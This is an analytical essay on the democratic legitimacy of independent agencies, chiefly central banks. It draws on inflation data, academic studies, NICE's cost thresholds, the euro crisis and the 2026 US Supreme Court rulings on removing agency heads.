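In 2021, when central banks' legal independence was near its highest level on record, inflation rose far above target almost everywhere. The table uses official consumer price statistics.

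| | Peak annual inflation | Return to target |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 9.1% (June 2022) | still 3.0% in September 2025 |
| **Euro area** | 10.6% (October 2022) | September 2024 |
| **United Kingdom** | 11.1% (October 2022) | May 2024, then above it again |
| **Switzerland** | 3.5% (August 2022) | June 2023 |
| **Turkey** | 85.5% (October 2022) | still 33% in September 2025 |

The Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England aim for 2% inflation, the Swiss National Bank for less than 2% and Turkey's central bank for 5%. The Federal Reserve's target formally refers to the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index, on which inflation peaked about two percentage points lower than on the consumer price index. From 2021, inflation in Britain and the euro area stayed above target for about three years.

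A country's peak inflation rate is weak evidence of how good its central bank is. Turkey appears to support the case for independence. Its president had dismissed three governors in under two years, and in late 2021 the central bank cut its interest rate from 19% to 14% while inflation was rising. But China's central bank answers to the government, and inflation there never reached 3% in 2022. In the euro area, one independent central bank set a single interest rate, yet in October 2022 inflation was 7.1% in France and 22.5% in Estonia. Energy prices, government subsidies and the exchange rate clearly mattered a great deal.

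The Federal Reserve first raised interest rates in March 2022, when US inflation was already close to 8%, and the European Central Bank waited until July, when euro area inflation was above 8%. Both had expected the surge to pass, so the delay was mainly a forecasting mistake rather than a response to political pressure. In the inflation model, independence removes the temptation to break a promise of low inflation, but it doesn't improve forecasts of gas prices or the effects of a pandemic.

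Independence may have helped more in bringing inflation back down. In the early 1980s, reducing American inflation pushed unemployment above 10%. This time, unemployment was still only a little above 4% in 2024. Public trust that the central bank would restore low inflation could explain the difference, but so could falling energy prices and the recovery of supply chains, and this episode doesn't let us separate these explanations. It does show that an independent central bank can miss its main target by eight or nine percentage points and take years to return to it.

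### Winners and losers

Posen argues that central bank independence hurts some people, because unemployment rises at least as much when an independent bank brings inflation down as when a dependent one does. If independence made a bank's promises to lower inflation more believable, unemployment should rise less. Alesina and Summers's averages over three decades could easily miss this harm, because people who lost their jobs in one recession don't show up in a national average that later recovers.

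Studies that directly measure who gains from interest-rate changes have reached different conclusions. *Innocent Bystanders?* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues, 2017) found that unexpected interest-rate rises in the United States increased inequality of income and consumption. *Monetary Policy and Inequality* (Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues, 2023) used records for the whole Danish population and found that lower interest rates raised incomes most for people who were well off, partly because they owned more shares and other risky assets. The American study used survey data that largely miss the very rich, which may explain some of the disagreement.

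Neither study compares independent central banks with dependent ones. To blame independence for an increase in inequality, we would need to know how elected politicians would have set the same interest rate and who would have benefited. So we mostly don't know who has gained or lost from independence itself, and low inflation is incomplete evidence that a central bank has served the common interest.

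### Telephone and electricity regulators

Governments face a similar temptation in utility regulation, which economists have also studied. *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2006) examined telephone markets in the European Union between 1997 and 2003. New companies had to pay the former monopoly to connect their calls. These fees were higher where the state still owned a large part of the former monopoly, which suggests that governments were protecting their own investment. The effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent of the government.

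Evidence from American electricity regulation is less favorable to expert bodies. In *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, Besley and Coate (2003) compared states where voters elect the regulators with states where politicians appoint them, and found that household electricity prices were lower in the states with elected regulators. They argue that few people choose a governor because of electricity prices, so a governor can appoint regulators who please the companies, but that prices become the main issue when regulators stand for election.

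Lower prices aren't necessarily better, because companies may invest less and power cuts may become more frequent. But the two studies are consistent with each other. Independence helped where the government had a stake in the outcome, and in the American case consumers did better when voters had more direct control.

### How large the advantage is

In rich countries, a rise in central bank independence of half the scale is associated with inflation about 3.3 percentage points lower a year in Carlstrom and Fuerst's estimate, and 3.7 points lower in both Campillo and Miron's simple comparison and the long-run estimate by Athanasopoulos and colleagues. All three measure much the same association, so their agreement doesn't show that independence lowered inflation. When Campillo and Miron add more controls, their figure falls by more than half and could be zero. Any estimate from zero to about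 four points is therefore defensible.

There is stronger evidence that central bank independence lowers inflation than there is for how much it does so. Klomp and de Haan still find an effect after correcting for publication bias, and Drechsel reaches a compatible conclusion from completely different data. A reduction of four percentage points would be a large benefit, because money loses half its value in about twelve years at 6% inflation and in about thirty-five years at 2%.

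Researchers have found that independent central banks were probably better, on average and over decades, at pursuing one easily measured goal than politicians who were tempted to neglect it. In *Central Bank Independence Revisited*, Balls, Howat and Stansbury draw the suitably limited conclusion that the central bank should keep its freedom to set interest rates, but that its mandate and the choice of its officials should stay under political control.

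Anyone who claims that another decision-maker is reliably better should at least say what it does better and compare its performance with that of the people it would replace, including during an unforeseen shock. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall in inflation central banks caused, even though central banks have half a century of data and a single numerical target.

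## What makes their authority legitimate besides results?

If economists cannot say how much independent central banks have lowered inflation, the banks' right to make decisions can hardly rest on that result alone. According to Scharpf, it generally rests on legislation, which parliament can change. People have no part in setting the interest rate, but they do take part, through their representatives, in deciding whether to delegate and on what terms. A central bank is therefore not a clear case of results replacing participation.

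Majone (1998) accepts this account, but *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* argues that politicians who transfer their powers to an agency cannot also transfer the legitimacy they gained by being elected. He considers this loss a drawback of delegation, and sometimes the largest one. John Locke had gone further and held that a legislature may not delegate its power to make laws at all, because the people only lent it that power. Democracies gave up Locke's rule long ago, but they still need to explain which tasks they may delegate and under what conditions.

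### Efficiency, redistribution and salience

Majone would delegate regulation that aims at efficiency to expert bodies and leave redistribution to elected politicians, because redistribution always has losers. Regulation that corrects market failures need not leave anyone worse off, but he argues, as Follesdal and Hix explain in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, that an elected majority would bend the rules towards its own short-term wishes, at the expense of the minority and of its own long-term interests.

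Scharpf's reply that efficient rules also create losers applies well beyond the jobs lost when governments opened up state monopolies. Free trade creates opportunities for exporters but removes protection from other producers, and any rule about competition helps some competitors against others. Suppose a regulator opens a telephone market, which saves customers £100 million a year and costs the old monopoly's workers £40 million in wages. Everyone could gain if the customers gave up part of their savings to compensate the workers. But the regulator cannot tax the customers, so the workers lose unless parliament steps in. In Majone's view, only politicians should decide whether such a reform is still worth making.

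He partly concedes this. He writes that an environmental rule may eliminate jobs, and that only elected politicians should resolve the conflict when such side effects are large. His distinction between efficiency and redistribution therefore works only if politicians can overrule the agency.

Moravcsik (2002), in *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'*, points out that the European Union was not mainly responsible for any of the five issues most salient to voters in most western European democracies: health care, education, law and order, pensions and social security, and taxation. Its officials had the most freedom in areas such as central banking, which national democracies also keep away from elections. Moravcsik gives three reasons why keeping decisions away from elections can be right. Specialists spare citizens work that few want to do, courts protect individuals and minorities against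 majorities, and insulated officials sometimes represent the majority better than politicians do. In trade policy, for instance, protected industries lobby hard while consumers hardly notice their losses.

Central banks fit this defence less well than courts do. Moravcsik himself places monetary policy "somewhere in the middle" on salience, because people care about the economy but don't connect it with how a central bank is set up. If voters are quiet because they don't know who is responsible, their silence is poor evidence that they agree, and it may end once inflation reaches 10%.

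Follesdal and Hix argue, against both Majone and Moravcsik, that a democracy needs open competition over who leads and what policies they pursue. Without it, they say, even good government is only enlightened authoritarianism. They are criticizing the European Union as a whole, where they find no such competition. The objection applies less to a national central bank because parties compete to form the government that can change its mandate, though this competition helps only if the parties sometimes argue about the mandate.

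### Tucker's seven criteria

Paul Tucker's *Unelected Power* (2018) gives the most detailed account of when delegation is legitimate. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he explains why the need for credible commitment is not enough to make delegation legitimate. Every part of government has trouble keeping promises, so this need alone could justify delegating almost everything, as Blinder once half suggested. Tucker therefore adds further criteria, and argues that a legislature should insulate an agency from everyday politics only after wide public debate and only if the task meets all seven criteria.

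We can test the criteria on two central bank tools. Central banks usually set a short-term interest rate. When that rate is close to zero, they can turn to quantitative easing, which means creating money to buy very large amounts of bonds. This raises bond prices and lowers long-term interest rates. The European Central Bank had spent €2.6 trillion on quantitative easing by December 2018. The same officials use both tools, usually under a law written with only interest rates in mind. The table gives a shortened version of Tucker's criteria, as reprinted by Money and Banking.

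| Criterion | Setting an interest rate | Large-scale asset purchases |
|---|---|---|
| **1. The goal can be specified** | Yes, as an inflation target | Partly, since purchases may also be meant to calm markets |
| **2. Preferences are stable and concern a major social cost** | Yes, few people want high inflation | Less clear, since economists disagree about how much harm very low inflation does |
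| **3. There is a problem of credible commitment** | Yes, politicians are tempted to cut rates too far | Yes, mainly about stopping, since purchases make government borrowing cheap |
| **4. The tools should work, and outside experts can judge them** | Mostly, after decades of use | Outside experts exist, but they understand the effects less well |
| **5. No big choices about distribution, values or political power** | Doubtful, since higher rates cost jobs | Hard to meet, since the bank chooses whose assets to buy |
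| **6. The legislature can oversee the agency and the regime** | Yes, it can compare inflation with the target | Harder, since nobody observes what would have happened without the purchases |
| **7. Public esteem can bind officials to the goal** | Yes, if people admire them for low inflation | Less reliable, since people may also admire them for rescuing markets |

Distributional effects cause the most trouble, even for interest rates. Van 't Klooster cites an estimate that when the Federal Reserve raises its rate by one percentage point, industrial production falls by 4.3% over two years, and prices start to fall only after that. Some people lose their jobs well before anybody benefits. Still, a change in interest rates affects the whole economy, and the central bank cannot aim it at particular people.

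Asset purchases directly benefit people who own assets. Van 't Klooster (2020), in *Unelected Power*, a review of Tucker's book, reports a Bank of England estimate that its purchases made the poorest tenth of households about £3,000 wealthier, while the wealthiest households gained £350,000 on average. The wealthiest gained more in pounds largely because they already owned more, so their share of all wealth did not necessarily increase.

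Buying company bonds also forces a central bank to favour some companies over others. The European Central Bank bought bonds issued by oil and gas companies, car makers, a luxury goods group and the airline Ryanair, and critics who examined the programme in 2016 found no renewable energy in it. Central banks try to avoid favouritism by buying roughly in proportion to what is on the market. But companies with high carbon emissions issue a lot of bonds, so this rule favours them. Buying more from green companies would favour those companies instead.

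On van 't Klooster's reading, Tucker's fifth criterion allows policies that affect distribution as long as the mandate settles the important choices. Tucker also thinks central banks should not try to steer credit to particular uses. Money and Banking concludes that the case for independence still holds, but calls for clear limits on asset purchases, with tighter ones for those that affect distribution most. One such limit would be a law restricting the bank to government bonds. The bank would then no longer choose between companies, though wealthy bondholders would still gain.

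### How to build the agency

Tucker adds five precepts for designing an agency once a legislature has decided to create one. Most of them are easier for a central bank to follow when it sets interest rates than when it buys assets.

- **Purposes and powers.** Legislators should state the agency's objectives and limits, and rank the objectives if there are several. A single inflation target does most of this for interest rates. For purchases, the European Central Bank's statute lets two thirds of its governing council adopt whatever further methods they see fit, which is hardly a limit.
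- **Procedures.** A committee of equals should decide by vote, and its members should serve long, staggered terms so that no single politician can fill it with allies. This suits both tools, but the bank's trading staff choose the particular bonds.
- **Operating principles.** The agency should publish how it plans to use its discretion. A committee can explain how it responds to inflation and unemployment. For purchases, it would also need to explain which assets it will buy and when it will sell them.
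- **Transparency.** Elected representatives need enough information to judge the agency and, separately, the law it works under. They can do this for purchases only if the bank publishes its forecasts and lets outsiders check them afterwards.
- **Emergencies.** The law should settle in advance what happens when a disaster takes the agency to the edge of its powers. Before using a legal power in a way that nobody had contemplated, officials should try to consult elected leaders, and only elected leaders should extend the agency's powers. Ordinary interest-rate decisions rarely raise this problem. Large purchases began as a crisis measure and continued for years.

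His last set of rules covers agencies with several missions. The missions must be closely connected, each must meet the seven criteria, and combining them must produce clearly better results. Each mission needs its own objectives and committee. Most members of each committee should serve only on that one, and the committees should keep one another fully informed.

A central bank sets interest rates to serve one goal, but its bond purchases can serve two, and these can conflict. In autumn 2022 the Bank of England bought government bonds to stop a panic in the bond market while it was raising interest rates to fight 10% inflation. Tucker's rules would not remove this conflict, but they would make clear which goal a purchase served and who was responsible for it.

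He also asks officials to keep out of public questions beyond their field. The European Central Bank did the opposite during the euro crisis, when it bought the bonds of five struggling countries and wrote to heads of government with advice on matters such as labour law.

### Choices that the mandate leaves open

In *Central Banks*, Van 't Klooster (2025) doubts Tucker's assumption that politicians can settle the value judgements in the mandate and leave the means to officials, and follows the decisions that lead from the law to a trade on the market. The legislature states a general goal, such as price stability. Outside Britain, the bank itself usually turns that goal into a number. Officials inside the bank choose a strategy, a committee sets the interest rate or the amount to buy, and staff carry out the trades.

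In 1998 the European Central Bank defined price stability as inflation below 2%, and in 2003 it changed this to below, but close to, 2%. It announced both definitions by press release, although the treaty does not explicitly give it the power to choose them. Few people objected, though choosing the number and deciding how fast to reach it are both value judgements.

The people making these judgements are an unusual group. Van 't Klooster cites data showing that, at twenty central banks between 1950 and 2000, 95% of board members were men and 47% had never worked outside finance or the civil service. Members from finance preferred higher interest rates than those from government.

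Van 't Klooster nevertheless defends delegation in principle, because voters may decide through their representatives that they want an independent central bank. He thinks ruling this out would wrongly limit voters, as the economist Paul Samuelson did when he told Congress in 1964 that a truly independent central bank had no place in American democracy. For van 't Klooster, the test is whether the government can justify giving up some policies it could have pursued in exchange for better monetary policy. He thinks asset purchases have upset this balance. They can help particular countries or industries, so governments give up more, while central bankers have no special skill in weighing inequality or climate change against inflation.

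Van 't Klooster also questions what it would mean for a central bank to fail Tucker's test. Tucker's principles contain between 17 and more than 40 conditions, depending on how one counts, and he presents them as necessary. It is hard to believe that an agency loses its legitimacy because, for example, society gives its officials too little prestige. The principles are more plausible as conditions that would together be enough for legitimacy. If so, an agency that makes large distributional choices isn't automatically illegitimate, but its defenders need an argument that Tucker has not supplied.

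Peter Dietsch, a philosopher, is most concerned about distribution. Van 't Klooster reports that Dietsch, Clément Fontan and François Claveau analysed central bankers' speeches and found that the bankers disclaim responsibility for the distributional effects of asset purchases. Tucker acknowledges these effects and holds elected governments ultimately responsible for them. This is a reasonable division of labour if governments act, for example by taxing some of the gains. In practice, according to van 't Klooster, central bankers say that governments spent too little and so forced them to buy assets, politicians blame the central bankers, and nobody accepts responsibility. Milton Friedman had noticed something similar by 1962, after reading every annual report of the Federal Reserve since 1913. The Federal Reserve described monetary policy as very powerful in good years and stressed how little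 it could do in bad ones.

Leah Downey, a political theorist, argues that we should judge delegation over time. A parliament may have good reasons to delegate, but if it never returns to the subject, its members gradually lose the knowledge and habit they would need to change course. Scharpf's reassurance that a new law could end an agency's independence then weakens every year, even though the constitution stays the same. Downey wants legislatures to revisit delegated policy regularly. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank reviewed their strategies in 2020 and 2021, but van 't Klooster points out that such reviews typically give elected governments no say.

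Tucker also wants legislators to revise mandates more often, but a mandate that is constantly revised could stop working as a commitment. As a compromise, Canada's government and central bank renew their agreement on the inflation target every five years. This gives politicians a regular chance to change the goal but makes it hard to change just before an election.

Central banks may also follow elected governments more closely than their legal independence suggests. Van 't Klooster gives the example of the Federal Reserve, which stayed out of an international network of central banks concerned with climate change under Donald Trump, then announced a few days after Joe Biden's election that it would join. Such responsiveness makes a clash with voters less likely, but it does not replace a clear mandate, because nobody outside the bank can tell whether its officials will adapt or refuse.

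### NICE and the price of a healthy year

Health care comes first on Moravcsik's list of salient issues, yet Britain delegated one of its hardest health care decisions to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). NICE decides whether new treatments are worth their price to the National Health Service in England, which normally has to pay for the medicines NICE recommends.

NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in a state that people consider half as good counts as 0.5. For more than twenty years, NICE normally accepted a treatment if each additional QALY cost less than £20,000, and wanted increasingly strong reasons as the cost approached £30,000. Suppose a new drug costs £16,000 more than the existing treatment and gives the average patient half a QALY more. Each additional QALY would cost £32,000,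 so NICE would usually have refused the drug.

This is a value judgement. The health service has a limited budget, so money spent on an expensive drug cannot be spent on other patients, and the threshold determines how much the drug has to achieve to justify that. NICE also makes other value judgements in public. Since 2022 it has given health gains for the most severely ill patients up to 1.7 times the usual weight. People who disagree can object to a specific number, and companies and patient groups can appeal against a particular recommendation. Central banks publish an inflation target, but they do not publish how many jobs they would sacrifice to reach it a year sooner, or how much inequality they would accept.

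In December 2025 the British government announced that the range would rise to £25,000–£35,000, and the change took effect in 2026. The drug in the example would now fall within the range. NICE had not asked for the increase. Ministers agreed to it in a deal with the United States, which had threatened tariffs on medicines and complained that Britain paid too little for new ones. Ministers also moved to give themselves the legal power to set the threshold.

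Elected ministers have a better claim than NICE to decide how much the country should spend on a year of healthy life. But their reasons for changing NICE's threshold had at least as much to do with trade as with patients. A fixed threshold also helps in negotiations, because a company that expects NICE to refuse a high price has a reason to offer a lower one. If ministers can raise the threshold, companies have a reason to lobby them instead, which is the problem of credible commitment again. But because the old threshold was public, everyone could see what ministers had changed and work out what it would cost.

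### Six conditions

Majone thinks the simplest way to make an agency accountable is to require it to give reasons for its decisions, which courts can then review and the public can dispute. American law has long required this of federal agencies. In Britain in the 1990s, by contrast, the law encouraged the new utility regulators to explain as little as possible, because courts could hardly review a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

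Politicians also need a way to overrule an agency, and Majone argues that it should be neither too easy nor too hard. If they can overrule it at will, the agency is not independent. If overruling it is nearly impossible, as with the European Central Bank, the agency loses legitimacy. His best example is the German Cartel Office. When it forbids a merger, the companies can appeal to the economics minister, who can overrule the office only openly and after obtaining the opinion of another independent body. Ministers have rarely done so. At Britain's National Rivers Authority, by contrast, the first head allegedly resigned because a minister had pressed for lenient treatment of a textile firm near his own constituency.

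The table combines these arguments into six conditions. Only one concerns results, and it requires that outsiders be able to measure them, not that they be good. An agency could meet all six and still perform badly, but the public would be able to find out and do something about it. Whether very good results could make up for failing the other five depends on what gives anyone a right to rule, which philosophers dispute.

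| Condition | What it requires | A case that meets it | A case that strains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authorisation** | Elected representatives decide to delegate, after public debate | Parliament gives the Bank of England control of interest rates | Central banks adopt tools that legislators never considered |
| **Bounded goal** | The law limits the task and ranks competing aims | New Zealand's 1989 law, with one negotiated target | The Federal Reserve's several unranked aims |
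| **Measurable result** | Outsiders can tell whether the agency succeeded | Inflation compared with a target | Financial stability, which has no agreed measure |
| **Reasons given** | The agency explains its decisions well enough for others to test them | American federal agencies | British utility regulators in the 1990s |
| **Contestability** | Those affected can challenge a decision and have it changed | Appeals against NICE's recommendations | Interest-rate decisions, which a worker who loses her job cannot appeal |
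| **Reversibility** | Elected representatives can in practice take the power back | Germany's Bundesbank before the euro, under an ordinary law | The European Central Bank |

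## What happens when their results fail or elected leaders turn against them?

Elected leaders would find it harder to take back power from the European Central Bank than from any other body discussed so far, because changing its mandate requires every member state's consent. This matters little while the bank's policies work, but during the euro crisis, which began in Greece in early 2010, those policies stopped working for much of the currency area. America's independent agencies faced a different challenge in 2025, when a president dismissed their leaders without claiming that they had done their jobs badly.

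### One interest rate for different economies

In *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity*, Scharpf (2012) concludes that the European Central Bank's authority can rest only on output, since no parliament can correct it as it could a national central bank. That is, its authority rests on the belief that it serves people better because parliaments cannot control it. Governments agreed to the arrangement unanimously, and parliaments or voters ratified it after long public debate. But people who consented in the early 1990s could not withdraw their consent once they saw the results.

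The bank then did what the treaty required, and inflation in the euro area averaged about 2% a year in its first decade. Scharpf therefore blames the economic theory behind the currency union, not the bank. He mostly doesn't blame government overspending either, since Ireland and Spain had cut their public debt far below the treaty's limit. According to the theory, an independent bank that keeps prices stable will also deliver steady growth, as long as governments avoid large deficits. This may be true of a single national economy, because the bank can set an interest rate that suits it. But the euro area combined very different economies, and several economists, most of them American, had warned that the theory would fail there.

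Suppose two countries of equal size share a currency, and prices rise by 1% a year in one and 3% in the other. Average inflation is 2%, which is the central bank's target, and the bank sets an interest rate of 2.5%. In the first country, borrowing costs 1.5% a year after inflation, which discourages investment in an economy that is already weak. In the second, it costs −0.5%, so people can gain by borrowing to buy a house even if its price rises only as fast as other prices. The shared interest rate therefore weakens the first economy further and overheats the second, even though average inflation may stay on target.

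In Scharpf's account, the common interest rate was too high for Germany, which had a long slump from 2001 to 2005. It was too low for Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy, where cheap credit fed a boom in spending and, in some places, house prices. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, these countries lost the foreign loans they depended on. Unemployment rose, their governments ran large deficits, and investors began to doubt that they could repay.

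Scharpf's explanation fits Spain and Ireland better than Greece, whose governments had borrowed heavily and misreported their deficits. He also calls the German recession deep, although output stagnated more than it fell. National regulators could also have restrained reckless lending. So the single interest rate was probably one cause among several. But his argument about legitimacy depends only on the weaker claim that a central bank can hit its target while its policy does serious harm, and the euro area's first decade supports that.

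### Nobody to vote out

Voters blamed their own governments. The German government lost office in 2005, and the governments of the five crisis countries later did too. People could see unemployment but not how the interest rate had contributed to it, and they could vote out only their national government.

The rescue made outside control visible. Other euro countries lent money on conditions that included budget cuts, public-sector layoffs and higher consumption taxes. Before Portugal's 2011 election, every party with a chance of governing had to promise to carry out the rescue programme whatever the result. Voters could still choose who governed them, but not the policy on the most important issue. Parliaments in most of the lending countries also had little choice, because governments presented each agreement as the only way to save the euro.

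European policymakers responded by moving more decisions away from national voters. Under a regulation adopted in 2011, the European Commission monitors each country's house prices, private debt, unemployment and other indicators, and recommends changes if the indicators pass certain limits. It can penalize a euro country that doesn't comply, unless a qualified majority of governments stops it. Scharpf points out that governments don't directly control most of these indicators, and that euro members had already given up control of interest rates and exchange rates, which they could once have used to influence them.

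He thinks policymakers drew this lesson because they never re-examined the theory. If the policy was sound, elected governments must have spoiled it and needed closer supervision. A body whose authority rests on its results has a strong interest in blaming others when those results are bad. Elections give an opposition a reason to offer a different diagnosis and a chance to act on it, though that diagnosis may not be better.

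### The promise that ended the panic

Scharpf finished his paper in July 2012, when Spain was paying more than 7% to borrow for ten years. On 26 July Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, said that within its mandate the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the bank offered to buy unlimited amounts of short-term bonds from countries that accepted a rescue programme. Spain's borrowing cost fell to just over 5% by the end of the year. The bank never had to buy any bonds under this offer. No country has left the euro, and several have joined since.

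Draghi's promise is the strongest argument from the crisis for the bank's independence. The governments of 17 countries had failed to calm investors for two years, partly because each had to persuade its own parliament. Investors believed Draghi because the bank could create money without asking any of those governments. The president of the Bundesbank opposed the plan, and a bank under German control might not have been able to make the promise. Scharpf had written that the output arguments for the rescue had lost most of their plausibility, but within weeks the bank had made them more plausible again.

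Although the European Central Bank saved the euro, it did not necessarily serve the people who used it. Unemployment passed 25% in both Spain and Greece, and many of those jobs might have been spared if the bank had promised earlier to defend the currency. The bank's success also did not give voters more control. In June 2015, when Greece's government called a referendum on its creditors' terms, the bank refused to increase its emergency lending to Greek banks, which then had to close. More than 61% of voters rejected the terms, but the government accepted a similar programme eight days later. The bank had reasons for limiting its loans to banks that might fail, but its decision put great pressure on Greece during a vote, and Greek voters could not hold it to account.

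### A German court asks for reasons

Some German citizens also challenged the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, basing their case on their right to vote. They argued that electing the German parliament means less if a European institution takes powers that Germany never gave it.

On 5 May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld, by seven votes to one, complaints about the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds. It found that the bank had exceeded its powers because it had not shown that it had weighed the benefits for its inflation target against the side effects on savers, house prices, public debt and struggling companies. The European Union's Court of Justice had approved the purchases in 2018, but the German judges called its reasoning incomprehensible and refused to follow it. They argued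 that the bank's independence from elected politicians weakens its democratic basis, so courts must hold it strictly to its mandate.

The judges wanted evidence of how the bank had reached its decision, so a good record on inflation would not have answered their objection. In the terms used earlier, they found a deficit of throughput legitimacy. They did not find that the purchases were bad policy or that the bank had illegally financed governments. The Bundesbank would have to stop taking part unless the bank explained its decision within three months. The bank released documents to the German government and parliament, parliament declared itself satisfied in July, and the purchases went on.

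The judgment gave Germans a way to contest the bank's decisions, but the bank also acts for people in the other euro countries. If every national constitutional court could set its own conditions, a common monetary policy would be nearly impossible. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany in 2021 and dropped them once the German government promised to respect the primacy of EU law. The two sides have not settled who has the final say on whether the bank has exceeded its mandate.

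### Trust did not follow inflation

Before the crisis, about half of people in the euro area said they tended to trust the European Central Bank, according to the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey. The share fell to a low of about a third in 2013 and 2014, and it fell especially far in countries with very high unemployment, such as Spain and Greece. By 2019 it had recovered to a little over 40%.

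The inflation that began in 2021 did much less damage. Trust slipped by a few percentage points, and in surveys from 2023 to 2025 more than 40% of people still said they trusted the bank. Support for the euro stayed high throughout and reached 83% in the euro area in spring 2025.

The bank lost the most trust while inflation was close to or below its target, and lost little when it missed the target by more than eight points. Its perceived legitimacy evidently did not depend mainly on inflation, the result named in its mandate. Unemployment seems to have mattered more, though people also lost trust in other European institutions during the crisis, and many may not have distinguished the bank from the rest. Either way, a body that meets its formal goal cannot count on the public to judge it by that goal.

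### Dismissal without a charge of failure

In the United States, Congress has long created agencies whose leaders the president could dismiss only for specified reasons. It relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Franklin Roosevelt could not dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission merely because he wanted someone more sympathetic to his views.

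In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he accused them of none of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

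Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, reasons from the constitution's statement that executive power belongs to "a President". The commission makes binding rules, enforces them and sues companies, all of which he counts as executive power. The people who use that power act for the president, so the president must be able to dismiss them. Roberts also argues that if the president controls the agencies, voters know whom to blame for bad decisions and can remove him. He adds that independence from the president does not produce rule by neutral experts and often just makes an agency more dependent on Congress.

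Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that some decisions should depend on judgement, expertise and the public good, and not only on who holds office. She argued that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built the modern government on the 1935 ruling, and that companies and ordinary people had made plans assuming that some officials would not decide by partisan advantage. Seats reserved for the other party mean little if the president can dismiss whoever fills them. After the dismissals, only two commissioners remained, both Republicans.

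Neither opinion is based on how well the commission had done its job. Roberts cites a $2.5 billion judgment that the commission won against Amazon in 2025 to show how much power the commissioners had, though a defender of expert agencies might count it as a success. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with Roberts, came closer to the question of expertise. He noted that William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, was a former congressman with ties to timber companies that the agency had investigated, and seemed to owe his post to party loyalty. This is a good reason not to assume that independent officials are experts, but one appointment in 1925 is weak evidence of how the agencies have performed since.

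Sotomayor says the old rule should be kept because the government functioned ably under it for more than ninety years. She does not support this with a measured comparison, and the evidence on telephone and electricity regulators suggests that the effects of independence vary. Most of her argument concerns authorisation. Both sides treat the agencies' authority as delegated but disagree about who had the right to set its terms, with the majority relying on the elected president and the dissent on the elected Congresses that wrote the laws.

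### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in office while she fought her dismissal. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025, the first time in the bank's 111 years that a president had tried to remove a governor. An official in his administration had accused her of claiming two homes as her main residence on mortgage applications in 2021, before she joined the bank. Cook denies the allegations, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026). Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook* reported no sign of a criminal investigation moving forward.

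Roberts wrote this opinion too, for a majority of five to four. Only he and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The law allows a president to dismiss a governor "for cause", and the Court held that:

- judges may review whether the president really had cause, and may keep the governor in office meanwhile;
- the cause must be substantial, depending on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties;
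- the governor must first get some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, which a post on social media telling her to resign did not give her;
- this protection is constitutional.

The last point is hard to reconcile with *Slaughter*, because the Federal Reserve also makes rules for private companies and penalises them. Roberts distinguishes the Federal Reserve by its history. The first Congress created a national bank in 1791 whose directors the president did not control, and a similar bank followed in 1816. He regards the Federal Reserve as the successor to these banks, adapted to a larger economy.

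Results matter more here than in *Slaughter*. Roberts writes that President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the second bank's charter in 1832 and then easily won re-election. Financial panics followed in 1837, 1857, 1873, 1893 and 1907, and Roberts attributes them largely to the lack of an independent central bank. About 130 banks failed in the 1907 panic. Kavanaugh adds that even temporary doubt about the Federal Reserve's independence could destabilise the American economy, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cites experts who fear higher inflation.

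This history is selective evidence about performance, since thousands of American banks failed in the early 1930s, when the Federal Reserve had existed for nearly two decades. The panics are also better evidence of the need for some central bank than of who should be able to dismiss its leaders. But Jackson's veto shows that an institution's achievements may not protect it from elected leaders. He destroyed an institution whose defenders thought it was working well, and voters took his side.

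In a dissent that would protect no agency's independence, Justice Clarence Thomas calls the majority's reasons policy arguments for an unaccountable agency. He argues that the early banks neither set monetary policy nor regulated other banks, and that the Federal Reserve's founders modelled it on Germany's central bank, not on an American tradition. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* also finds Roberts's reading of history convenient but questionable. Justice Elena Kagan, whose view would protect all the agencies, had objected in 2025 when the Court's order in an earlier case set the Federal Reserve apart from the others. Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) reported that she wrote that its independence rests on the same foundations as theirs.

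The critics are right that the two rulings are hard to reconcile. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the three liberal justices asked in their *Slaughter* dissent why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the new rule. The economic stakes probably explain the exception better than the history does. Investors would react immediately to a threat to the Federal Reserve, while the harm from a weaker Chemical Safety Board might build slowly and go unnoticed. If so, expected results helped the Federal Reserve keep its independence, but only because five justices could also find a legal basis for it.

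### After the rulings

Trump welcomed the *Slaughter* decision as a great increase in presidential power, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. The president can probably now fire the leaders of dozens of other agencies at will, including those responsible for nuclear safety and dangerous products. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the decision's language was broad enough to give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. The Court left open what happens to specialised courts and lower-ranking officials.

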